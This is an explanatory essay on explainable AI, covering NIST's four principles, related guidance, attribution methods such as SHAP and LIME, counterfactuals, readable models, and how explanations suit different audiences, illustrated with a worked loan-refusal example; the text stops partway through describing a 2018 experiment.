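# Principles of explainable AI: how explanations affect understanding and trust

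## What explainable AI is and the four principles proposed for it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the effort to build AI systems that give people usable reasons for their outputs. The need arises because engineers today seldom write out the rules that lead from an input to an output. Instead, they pick a general form of model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. When such a model scores a loan application as too risky, the applicant cannot see why. Often the engineer who trained it cannot either, because there are only the internal numbers to inspect, and a large model has billions of them.

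MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a particular diagnosis. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that traces of this sort didn't give users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself an explanation they can understand. Later models that learned from data didn't provide even a trace. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that a model can be a "black box" either because it is too complicated for any human to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Better explanation methods help mainly with the complexity.

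### The NIST principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, published a draft list of principles for explainable AI in August 2020 and the final version in September 2021. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) present the list as a roadmap for later measurement, reasoning that nobody can measure the quality of explanations without first deciding what a good one is.

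"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The output is whatever the system returns or does in performing its task, such as a loan decision, a list of recommended films or the steering of a car. The process is everything behind the output, including the design, the workflow, the documentation and information about the data that developers used. The definition is deliberately broad, and covers both a coloured overlay showing which parts of a photograph influenced a classifier and a file describing where the training data came from.

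The four principles, in the wording of 2021, are these:

- Explanation. The system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes".
- Meaningful. Its explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
- Explanation Accuracy. The explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or is true to the system's process, or both.
- Knowledge Limits. The system "only operates under conditions for which it was designed" and, besides that, only when it has "sufficient confidence in its output".

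The Explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system that attached the same stock sentence to every answer would meet it. The Meaningful principle adds a requirement that Phillips and colleagues consider met only if the intended recipient actually understands the explanation. A system could still meet both principles and mislead everyone. If the bank's model marked the applicant down for her postcode but the screen displayed "income too low", she would receive a clear but false reason.

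Explanation Accuracy rules that case out. It applies to the explanation of a decision and is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was right. A system can explain a correct answer wrongly, or accurately describe the bad reasoning behind an error. Knowledge Limits restricts when the system should answer at all. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a classifier for bird species. It should report that it finds no bird when shown an apple. If theAI is shown a blurred bird, it should report that it has detected a bird but that the picture is too poor to identify the species.

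Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a tension between clarity and accuracy. A neuroscience professor might describe a finding to a colleague in full technical detail, to an undergraduate in outline, and to friends more simply still, with each simpler version leaving out more. An alert reading "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" omits nearly everything, including why forecasters issued it, but it is the right explanation for people who need to find shelter. The principle therefore allows different measures of accuracy, with the level of detail depending on audience and purpose.

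The principles set a higher standard for machines than people usually meet when they explain their own decisions. Phillips and colleagues judged human explanations by these principles and found the explanations largely unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had not made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone, and most kinds of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries mislead or confuse jurors.

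The report stated in 2021 that no known system could hold a two-way exchange, in which a person probes an explanation and the machine asks questions back. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, now do this on request. This makes the Explanation principle very easy to satisfy, but it does not show that the fluent reasons a chatbot gives are the real reasons for its output.

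### What NIST conceded between draft and final text

NIST took comments on the draft from 17 August to 15 October 2020, according to its *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020). ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* reproduces the draft's wording, and its small differences from the later wording have a large effect.

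| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final text, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for "all outputs" | Reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation Accuracy | True to the process that generated the output | True to the reason for the output, to the system's process, or to both |
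| Knowledge Limits | Designed conditions *or* sufficient confidence | Designed conditions *and* sufficient confidence |

The draft would have required a lender's system to give a reason for every loan it refused. Under the final text, the lender could satisfy the Explanation principle by publishing a description of the system's design and training data, without explaining any individual refusal. The phrase "delivers or contains" weakens the requirement slightly further, since the evidence may stay in the system until somebody retrieves it. Phillips and colleagues also state that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they propose the principles only for systems intended or required to be explainable.

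The new audience clause concedes something else: no explanation can be clear to everyone who meets it. When NIST announced the draft, Phillips made the point with two characters from *Star Trek*. A doctor may want only Spock's technical account of why the machine recommends a treatment, while the patient may prefer Kirk's version of what it means for his life. Tying the test to an intended audience makes it possible to run the test at all. It also lets the developer choose the audience. A system whose explanations only engineers can follow passes if engineers were the intended readers, and the person refused the loan may never enter into it. (The abstract of the final report still has "individual users", apparently a leftover.)

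Only Knowledge Limits became stricter. Taken literally, the draft's "or" allowed a system to answer outside the conditions it was designed for if it was confident, and to answer without confidence if it stayed within those conditions. The second permission can hardly have been intended, because the draft, as quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'*, also said that a system with too little confidence "should not supply a decision to the user".

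### Other lists, other purposes

The US defence department's research agency, DARPA, approached the subject from the user's perspective. It formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, who describe the programme from the inside, give its aim as systems that end users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". In one of their examples, an intelligence analyst must decide which alerts to pursue from a system that often raises false alarms. In another, an operator must judge whether an autonomous vehicle can handle its next mission. Both need to know when the system will fail. The word "appropriately" is important to this aim, but it is missing from the abstract of *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), which gives the goal as helping users to "understand, trust, and effectively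 manage" AI systems.

In the United Kingdom, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The guidance also has four principles, but they mostly differ from NIST's. ICO's *The principles to follow* lists them: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the impact of the system on individuals and society. They apply to the organisation that uses the AI, which must make somebody responsible for explanations and give people a capable human contact with whom they can query or contest a decision. The transparency principle includes giving a "truthful and meaningful explanation", which combines two of NIST's principles, clarity and truth. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* states that the guidance is now under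 review because of a data law that came into force in June 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, likewise addresses people and firms. Under the current text of its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build and run AI should give plain information about the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", and give people harmed by the output enough information to challenge it. The OECD warns that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate, because developers might have to reduce the variables to a number humans can follow.

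Rudin disputes this, and her proposal goes further than any of these lists. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to stop producing post-hoc explanations, which are made after the fact for models that nobody can read directly. She wants them to use self-interpretable models instead, such as short sets of rules that a person can read as their own explanation. Part of her argument is that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

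That reasoning is strongest against an explanation meant to stand in for a whole model. It has less force against one that names the main factor in a single decision, which can be true without being complete. But Rudin also makes a second point that does not depend on completeness. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An "explanation" that cites race could reproduce the model's predictions well, but the reason it gave would be false because the model never uses race.

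### Whether clarity or truth comes first

All these authors and bodies accept that a good explanation depends on who receives it and why. Most also separate whether people can understand an explanation from whether it is true. Phillips and colleagues found the same separation in earlier work, and identified the relative importance of the two as a key disagreement in the field. They did not settle it, saying that the answer depends on the context, users and task.

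Rudin puts truth first, and favours self-interpretable models as a way to have both truth and comprehensibility. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher quoted by Phillips and colleagues, compares faithfulness to the court oath to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The newest international document, a specification on explainability known as TS 6254, gives more weight to comprehension. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write technical standards for computing, published it in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as the property of a system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. This makes comprehension part of the definition, whereas NIST made it a separate principle.

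The ISO/IEC definition does not require an explanation to reflect how the system reached its decision. ISO/IEC distinguish a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a *justification*, which would be sufficient for choosing that decision whether or not it played any part. Either counts as an explanation if it is expressed so that humans can understand it. The bank's "income too low" could qualify as a justification if a low income would have been enough for a refusal, even though the postcode caused this one. ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

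Their reason is sensible because several paths often lead from an input to an output, and someone who wants a different result next time benefits most from hearing about the parts she can change. This supports leaving things out, but not replacing the real reason with a different one, and the definition of justification permits both. The risks that Phillips and colleagues list support the same distinction. People may ignore an explanation they cannot understand, whereas an inaccurate one can lead a face examiner to a wrong decision or a court to a miscarriage of justice. On this evidence, it is reasonable to omit details to make an explanation clearer, but not to include inaccurate ones.

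### Where the principles stand in 2026

The NIST principles are not binding. Phillips and colleagues present them as a proposal for others to refine, and treat explainability as one of several characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside accuracy, privacy, safety and fairness. They also noted that AI needed a general framework for managing risk, on which NIST had just asked the public for information. NIST then produced the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which it is now revising. In a July 2025 plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan did not call for removing explainability. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The wording of the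 four principles has not changed since September 2021.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 states that explainability can help users decide how much to rely on a system, a matter the four principles leave out. It also lists "strengthening the confidence in the system" among the objectives of explainability. That is a different aim, because users may already have too much confidence in a system that often errs.

### The chain from explanation to reliance

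None of the four principles mentions trust, and Phillips and colleagues explicitly leave aside how people use a system after its release. Trust is still a large part of why they wrote the report. They open with the story of one author's father, who had cancer and trusted his treatment because his oncologist took him through the options, answered his questions and gave him an explanation he could understand. They then write that "it can be assumed" that a failure to give reasons can affect how far users trust a system. The story illustrates this assumption, but the father's trust came from a clear explanation and a kind manner, and neither shows whether the treatment deserved it.

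DARPA's researchers drew the sequence out. In a model from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which Gunning and Aha reproduce, an explanation contributes to the user's mental model, the internal picture from which a person predicts what a system will do. The mental model and the system's recommendations together may improve the user's performance or worsen it, and from all this comes trust, appropriate or inappropriate. With the user's final act added, the chain runs as follows:

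- Explanation: the system supplies evidence, support or reasoning about an output or about the process behind it.
- Comprehension: the user grasps how the system behaves, and can show it by what he or she does, for example by predicting the next output.
- Appropriate trust: the user's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation matches how trustworthy the system is.
- Appropriate reliance: the user follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

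Each step is an empirical claim that can be false even if the others are true. The reasons for a system's output may never reach the person who needs them. Someone may read an explanation and think they understand the system, yet predict its behaviour no better than before. A user may understand a system well and still trust it too much, or may distrust its advice but follow it anyway because they are short of time at the end of a shift. Gunning and Aha concluded that explainability could not be measured by inspecting a model automatically, so DARPA's teams had to run experiments in which people performed a task with explanations, with partial explanations, with no explanations, and with a conventional system that could not provide them.

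## What a system can give as an explanation

The Explanation principle requires only that a system supply reasons, so very different kinds of explanation can satisfy it. One invented loan refusal is enough to compare most of them. A bank's model gives each applicant a score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 590. The average applicant earns £28,000 a year, owes £4,000 and scores 600. One woman earns £38,000 and owes £14,000. She scores 570, so the bank turns her down. Nobody can understand the model by inspecting it, but the bank can run it on any figures and see the resulting score.

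### Sharing out the score

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. To calculate one, the bank needs the scores the model would give on partial information. With nothing known about the applicant, her score is the average, 600. It is 620 with only her income known, 560 with only her debt known, and 570 with both known.

These four scores don't settle how much each item contributed, because the answer depends on which one the bank adds first:

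| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 600 to 620: +20 | 620 to 570: −50 |
| Debt first | 560 to 570: +10 | 600 to 560: −40 |
| Average | +15 | −45 |

In this model a good salary counts for less when the applicant owes a lot, so her income adds 20 points on its own but only 10 once her debt is included. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them jointly. Her income's value is +15 and her debt's is −45, which sum to −30, the difference between her score of 570 and the average of 600.

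For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a group of features already in the calculation, |*S*| is the number of features in that group, and *v*(*S*) is the score the group gives. The square bracket is what feature *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before *i*, and with two features it is always one half.

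*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a reason to divide the total using Shapley values. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and if developers change the model so that a feature contributes more, that feature's number never falls.

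The applicant can learn from these values that her debt lowered her score and that her income raised it by much less. But they don't fully explain why she was refused, because they only divide up the difference between her score and the average applicant's. She missed the pass mark by 20 points, whereas the values total 30 because they are measured from the average of 600. The −45 for debt also doesn't predict how much she would gain by cutting her debt to the average. If she did, the model would give her 620, a gain of 50.

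The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate a refused applicant who has a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and is using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributes most to her shortfall. When she is compared with people who passed with payment histories more like hers, and who use 27% of their credit on average, her credit use contributes most, although neither her file nor the model has changed. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on credit refusals, describe comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants, so a lender could truthfully give the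 same person different main reasons.

Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish an item's contribution to the score from the information it provides about the risk of default. Suppose that 10% of people with a given record default, and that including an applicant's card balances raises the figure to 20%. The balances then multiply the odds of default by 2.25. If her missed payments had already indicated the same trouble, the balances would add little information, yet the model might still deduct many points for them. An attribution of the score shows how the model calculated it, but not whether that calculation is a sound assessment of her finances.

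### How LIME and SHAP work

Two pieces of software produce many of the attributions in use. The older is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It treats the model as a black box and fits a simple model around a single case:

1. It describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
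2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random. With a table of figures, it varies the figures instead.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It weights the copies, giving more weight to those closest to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of the parts. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

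Formally, LIME selects the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). *L* measures how poorly *g* matches the black box *f* in the neighbourhood that the weights *π* define, and *Ω* is a penalty that grows with the complexity of *g*. LIME's results are slopes, unlike the Shapley values, which were shares of a total. For the refused applicant, LIME would estimate that each extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by about 5 points and each extra £1,000 of income raises it by about 1.

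A list like this can reveal that a model reaches correct answers by relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

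The explanation holds only near the case in question, and a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere. If the model's behaviour is very irregular even near that case, no straight line will describe it. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone runs through the whole picture, so removing patches one by one will never reveal that the model relies on it.

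SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the Shapley values themselves. This is difficult because most models can't accept missing values and because the number of possible groups of features grows quickly. The loan example needed four scores, but a model with twenty features has more than a million groups. SHAP fills in the missing values with values from other people's files, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. One version, Kernel SHAP, does this for a sample of groups and then fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. LIME's designers chose their weights by rule of thumb, while Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. These weights are largest for groups that contain almost none or almost all of the features.

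When attribution software fills in values for omitted features, it usually assumes that features vary independently. In real bank data they are related, so the software may combine a student's income with a landlord's mortgage. The attribution then depends partly on how the model scores people who do not exist.

### Saliency maps

LIME's slopes for the loan show how far the score moves when a figure changes slightly. A saliency map does the same for the pixels of a photograph. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the network's score for a class, such as "dog", and calculate its derivative with respect to every pixel. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most.

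Such maps tend to look speckled. A later method, Grad-CAM, shows clearer regions but with less sharpness. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains how it works. A late layer of the network holds several coarse grids, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the class score is to each channel and averages that sensitivity into one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive part. This produces a blurry heatmap of the regions that raised the score.

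A saliency map can show a user where to look for trouble. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on the image to show the type of equipment used. A bright patch over that word would give a radiologist good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the map doesn't show what the network does with a region. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, so neither can explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

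### Counterfactuals and past cases

The refused applicant may care less about how her score came about than about how to get a loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. If she had owed £10,000 instead of £14,000, and everything else had stayed the same, she would have scored 590 and the bank would have lent to her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a different one. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works, which protects its trade secrets.

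There is rarely just one counterfactual. An income of £58,000 would also have brought her to 590, as would an income of about £47,000 with debts of £12,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but someone has to decide how a pound of debt compares with a pound of income. Wachter and colleagues leave that decision open. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the closest one, and that the choice should depend partly on what the person can change.

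A counterfactual gives her a target but leaves out everything she would not need to change. If the model also lowered her score because of her postcode, the statement about her debt would still be true, but it wouldn't tell her about the postcode. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ from person to person, and that the calculation leaves out facts that aren't in the database. Repaying £4,000 may be easy for someone with savings the bank can't see, and impossible for someone else.

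The EU's highest court has found that people are entitled to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, although Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the law contained no binding right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, which concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court said that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result "could in particular be appropriate", but that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The company must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a counterfactual may not be sufficient by itself.

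The bank could also show the applicant a similar past case. For example, last year it lent to a man who earned £37,000 and owed £15,000, and he stopped paying within eight months. Most people find an example easy to follow, and she can dispute the comparison, perhaps by pointing out that he had just lost his job and she has not. But she cannot tell from it which similarities counted, or how many similar borrowers repaid in full. The resemblance also doesn't prove that his case affected the decision on hers. Phillips and colleagues describe a method developers can use to estimate how much each training example influenced a particular decision.

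### One decision or the whole model

All of these explanations are local, meaning they concern one decision or a few. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. A common form is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for debt, the bank takes the data on all its past applicants, sets every debt to zero, runs the model and averages the scores. It then repeats this with every debt set to £1,000, then £2,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve.

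For the bank's model, the curve would fall by 4 points per £1,000 of debt, although near the refused applicant each £1,000 lowers the score by 5. Both figures are correct because the model penalises debt more at higher incomes, and she earns more than average. The curve could show a regulator that the model penalises debt steadily, without strange jumps. The applicant could not use it to check her own refusal, because averaging hides the interaction between income and debt that affected her.

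Another approach is to collect local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small, varied set of cases whose LIME explanations together cover the features that matter most. These explanations are less tidy than a curve, but the reader can see where the model treats different people differently.

### Models that people can read

With a self-interpretable model, the same text explains every decision and the whole system. The bank could discard its scores and use three rules:

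- If the applicant owes more than £10,000 and earns less than £58,000, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has missed two payments in the past year, refuse.
- Otherwise, lend.

The applicant can trace her refusal to the first rule, check the figures against her own records and see that every other applicant faces the same rules. The rules fully describe how the bank reaches a decision. They don't justify the £10,000 limit, though, and they are cruder than the score. If she reduced her debts to £12,000 and found a job paying £47,000, she would pass under the score but fail under the rules.

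Rudin gives a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

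### Whether readable models cost accuracy

The case for post-hoc explanations would be weak if readable models were always as accurate as black boxes. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the conventional view that more interpretable models tend to be less accurate, because simple models do only modestly well, particularly on complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and points out that a well-known DARPA chart of it was not based on data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions much more.

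On tabular data, interpretable models have measured slightly less accurate than black boxes. Researchers often report the difference in AUC, which in credit scoring is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so guessing scores 0.5. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on credit data and found that ensembles, which combine many models, gained 0.03 to 0.05. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a gap of similar size on real datasets from several fields. Their black boxes averaged 0.917 and a plain linear model 0.883. An additive model, which draws one curve per feature and adds the values read from the curves, reached 0.900.

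The additive model thus recovered half of the difference, and a person can still inspect it curve by curve. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions that separate curves cannot represent, like the one between income and debt in the loan example. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven modern additive models against seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists by only a limited margin.

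In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen readable models on 216 datasets and found that those designed to be as small as possible took significantly longer to train. No method was reliably best on classification tasks, so a bank would have to try several. The study compared readable models only with one another, so its results don't show how far any of them falls behind a black box.

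"Readable" is a loose term, since someone can memorise three rules but not thirty curves. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as contentious and mentions the lack of an objective measure of interpretability as part of the dispute. Rudin has the stronger argument for loan files and similar tables. A lender should at least have to show what its black box gains over the best readable alternative. Her case is weaker for photographs and free text, which don't come divided into meaningful features, and nobody has a readable model that can do what an LLM does. She accepts that deep networks brought major gains in image recognition, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

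### Purpose, detail, interaction and format

Phillips and colleagues classify explanations by purpose and style. The purpose is the reason someone asks. The refused applicant wants to know what to do next, a developer wants to find a fault, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank is obeying the law. Style has three elements:

- Detail runs from sparse, such as "system processes slowed because of overheating", to a full report on how the system works.
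- Interaction has three levels. In a *declarative* explanation the system gives a fixed account and the exchange ends there. In a *one-way* interaction the user can put different queries to the system. In a *two-way* interaction the system can also ask questions back or suggest other lines of enquiry.
- Format covers graphs and images, written or spoken words, and alerts such as sirens and flashing lights, which can reach people who are not paying attention.

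A refusal letter that lists two reasons is declarative. A web page where the applicant can enter other incomes and debts and watch the score change is one-way. The exchange would be two-way if the system asked whether any of the £14,000 was a student loan and then explained how that would affect her application. Phillips and colleagues classed most explanation methods of 2021 as declarative.

### What language models offer

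LLMs allow the two-way exchange that was missing in 2021, and they have added new forms of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms: highlights, written rationales and reasoning traces. Highlights are produced by applying older methods, including LIME and Shapley values, to the words of the input. In Sun's fact-checking example, the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores for individual words cannot show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, so some methods also score pairs and longer passages.

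Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file and its lending policy to an LLM and asks it to decide. A *written rationale* is a few sentences of prose giving reasons for the decision, for example that her debts are high relative to her income. It is the easiest form of explanation to read, and she can learn the bank's stated reasons from it. But the LLM generates the rationale in the same way as any other text, and Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process behind the decision.

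A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. It might list her income and debts, work out the ratio between them, compare this with the policy and then refuse. Because the model generates its answer from all the text so far, the trace can influence the decision, which a rationale written afterwards cannot. A reader may find the step where a figure went wrong. However, the trace may leave out things that affected the answer, and some chatbots display only a summary of it. Researchers have developed separate tests of whether traces accurately reflect how the model reaches its answers.

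*Cited sources* point outside the model. An LLM that refuses a loan might cite a clause in the lending policy and a debt in the applicant's credit file. The applicant can open both to check whether the clause says what the LLM claims and whether the debt is hers. Citations count as "support" under NIST's definition of an explanation, but a clause can support a refusal without having influenced it.

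In a *conversation*, the applicant can ask for a simpler version, challenge a reason or ask about something the first explanation left out. The LLM can also ask her what she wants to know and adapt its reply. A developer, a regulator and an applicant can therefore get different levels of detail about the same decision, which a fixed letter can't provide. How much the applicant learns about the decision itself depends on how the software handles her question. If she asks what would have happened with debts of £10,000, it can rerun the decision with that figure and report the result, which is a counterfactual, or it can generate a plausible answer without rerunning anything. The two replies may look the same to her, so the bank should show when it has rerun the decision and with which figures.

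## Making an explanation understandable to its audience

A bank's explanation of its model can be correct and complete but still fail the Meaningful principle if the refused applicant doesn't understand it. Phillips and colleagues point out that what people find meaningful depends on what they already know, their role, and their experience with a system. A new loan officer may need a sentence about every factor, but find that much detail annoying three months later.

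### What people want when they ask why

Philosophers and psychologists had studied everyday explanations for decades before the current interest in explainable AI. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the alternative unspoken. When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she probably means "rather than lending to me", and the answer is that she owes £4,000 too much. But she might mean "when you lent to my colleague on the same salary", in which case the answer is whatever differs between the two files. The Shapley values for her loan are based on a comparison with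 the average applicant, which she is unlikely to have in mind.

Miller and colleagues, in *Explainable AI* (2017), cite Lipton's argument that answering a contrastive question often takes less work than listing every cause, because the answer needs only the difference between two cases. Phillips and colleagues note, however, that people may find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else. The bank could therefore choose its reasons by comparing her file with one that passed, then state them as reasons for the refusal.

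People also expect an explanation to give only some of the causes. A complete explanation of the refusal would include every past borrower in the training data and the bank's choice of pass mark. Miller finds that people pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, and that cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. A bank that selects the causes for the applicant can make the refusal easier to understand, but it can also leave out an important one, such as her postcode.

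People find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. If the bank tells the applicant that people with records like hers often default, she may reasonably ask why. Miller finds that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with it. But the bank's model learned only that debt and default are correlated, so anyone who explains why is adding something that the model does not contain.

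Finally, Miller describes explanation as a social process in which one person passes knowledge to another and adapts it to what the other already seems to believe. Suppose the applicant knows that banks dislike debt but thinks she owes only £4,000. She needs to hear that her file shows £14,000, not that debt counts against her.

### One refusal, four audiences

The same refusal raises different questions for different people:

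| Audience | Question | An explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me rather than lend to me? | Your debts are too high for your income. With debts of £10,000 instead of £14,000, you would have passed. |
| Loan officer | Should I let this refusal stand or send it for review? | She missed the pass mark by 20 points, mainly because of debt. The model has no information about savings at other banks. |
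| Regulator | Does the bank treat some groups worse than others with similar finances? | A list of every input, the effect of each on scores across all past applicants, and refusal rates by group. |
| Developer | Has the model learned something false? | Her income adds 20 points on its own but 10 once the model has her debt. Check that enough past borrowers combined high incomes with high debts to support this pattern. |

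All four explanations can be true of the same model, but they are poor substitutes for one another. The applicant cannot use the explanation written for the developer, and the regulator could not detect discrimination from the one written for the applicant.

Developers are likely to write explanations for people like themselves. Miller borrows the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to describe this problem, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found a mismatch between experts and users when they reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the experts put more weight on technical details and performance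 figures. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this mismatch is, but it could affect many doctors. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey from late 2024 in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of an AI system's output in a clinical scenario. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, as Miller's review would predict. The stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations than the physicians did. One possible reason is that a patient, like a refused applicant, wants to know what would have to change. But the stand-ins were not facing a diagnosis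 of their own, and their higher satisfaction does not mean they understood the explanations better.

### When showing more of the model helps less

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find what they need when shown the whole model, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

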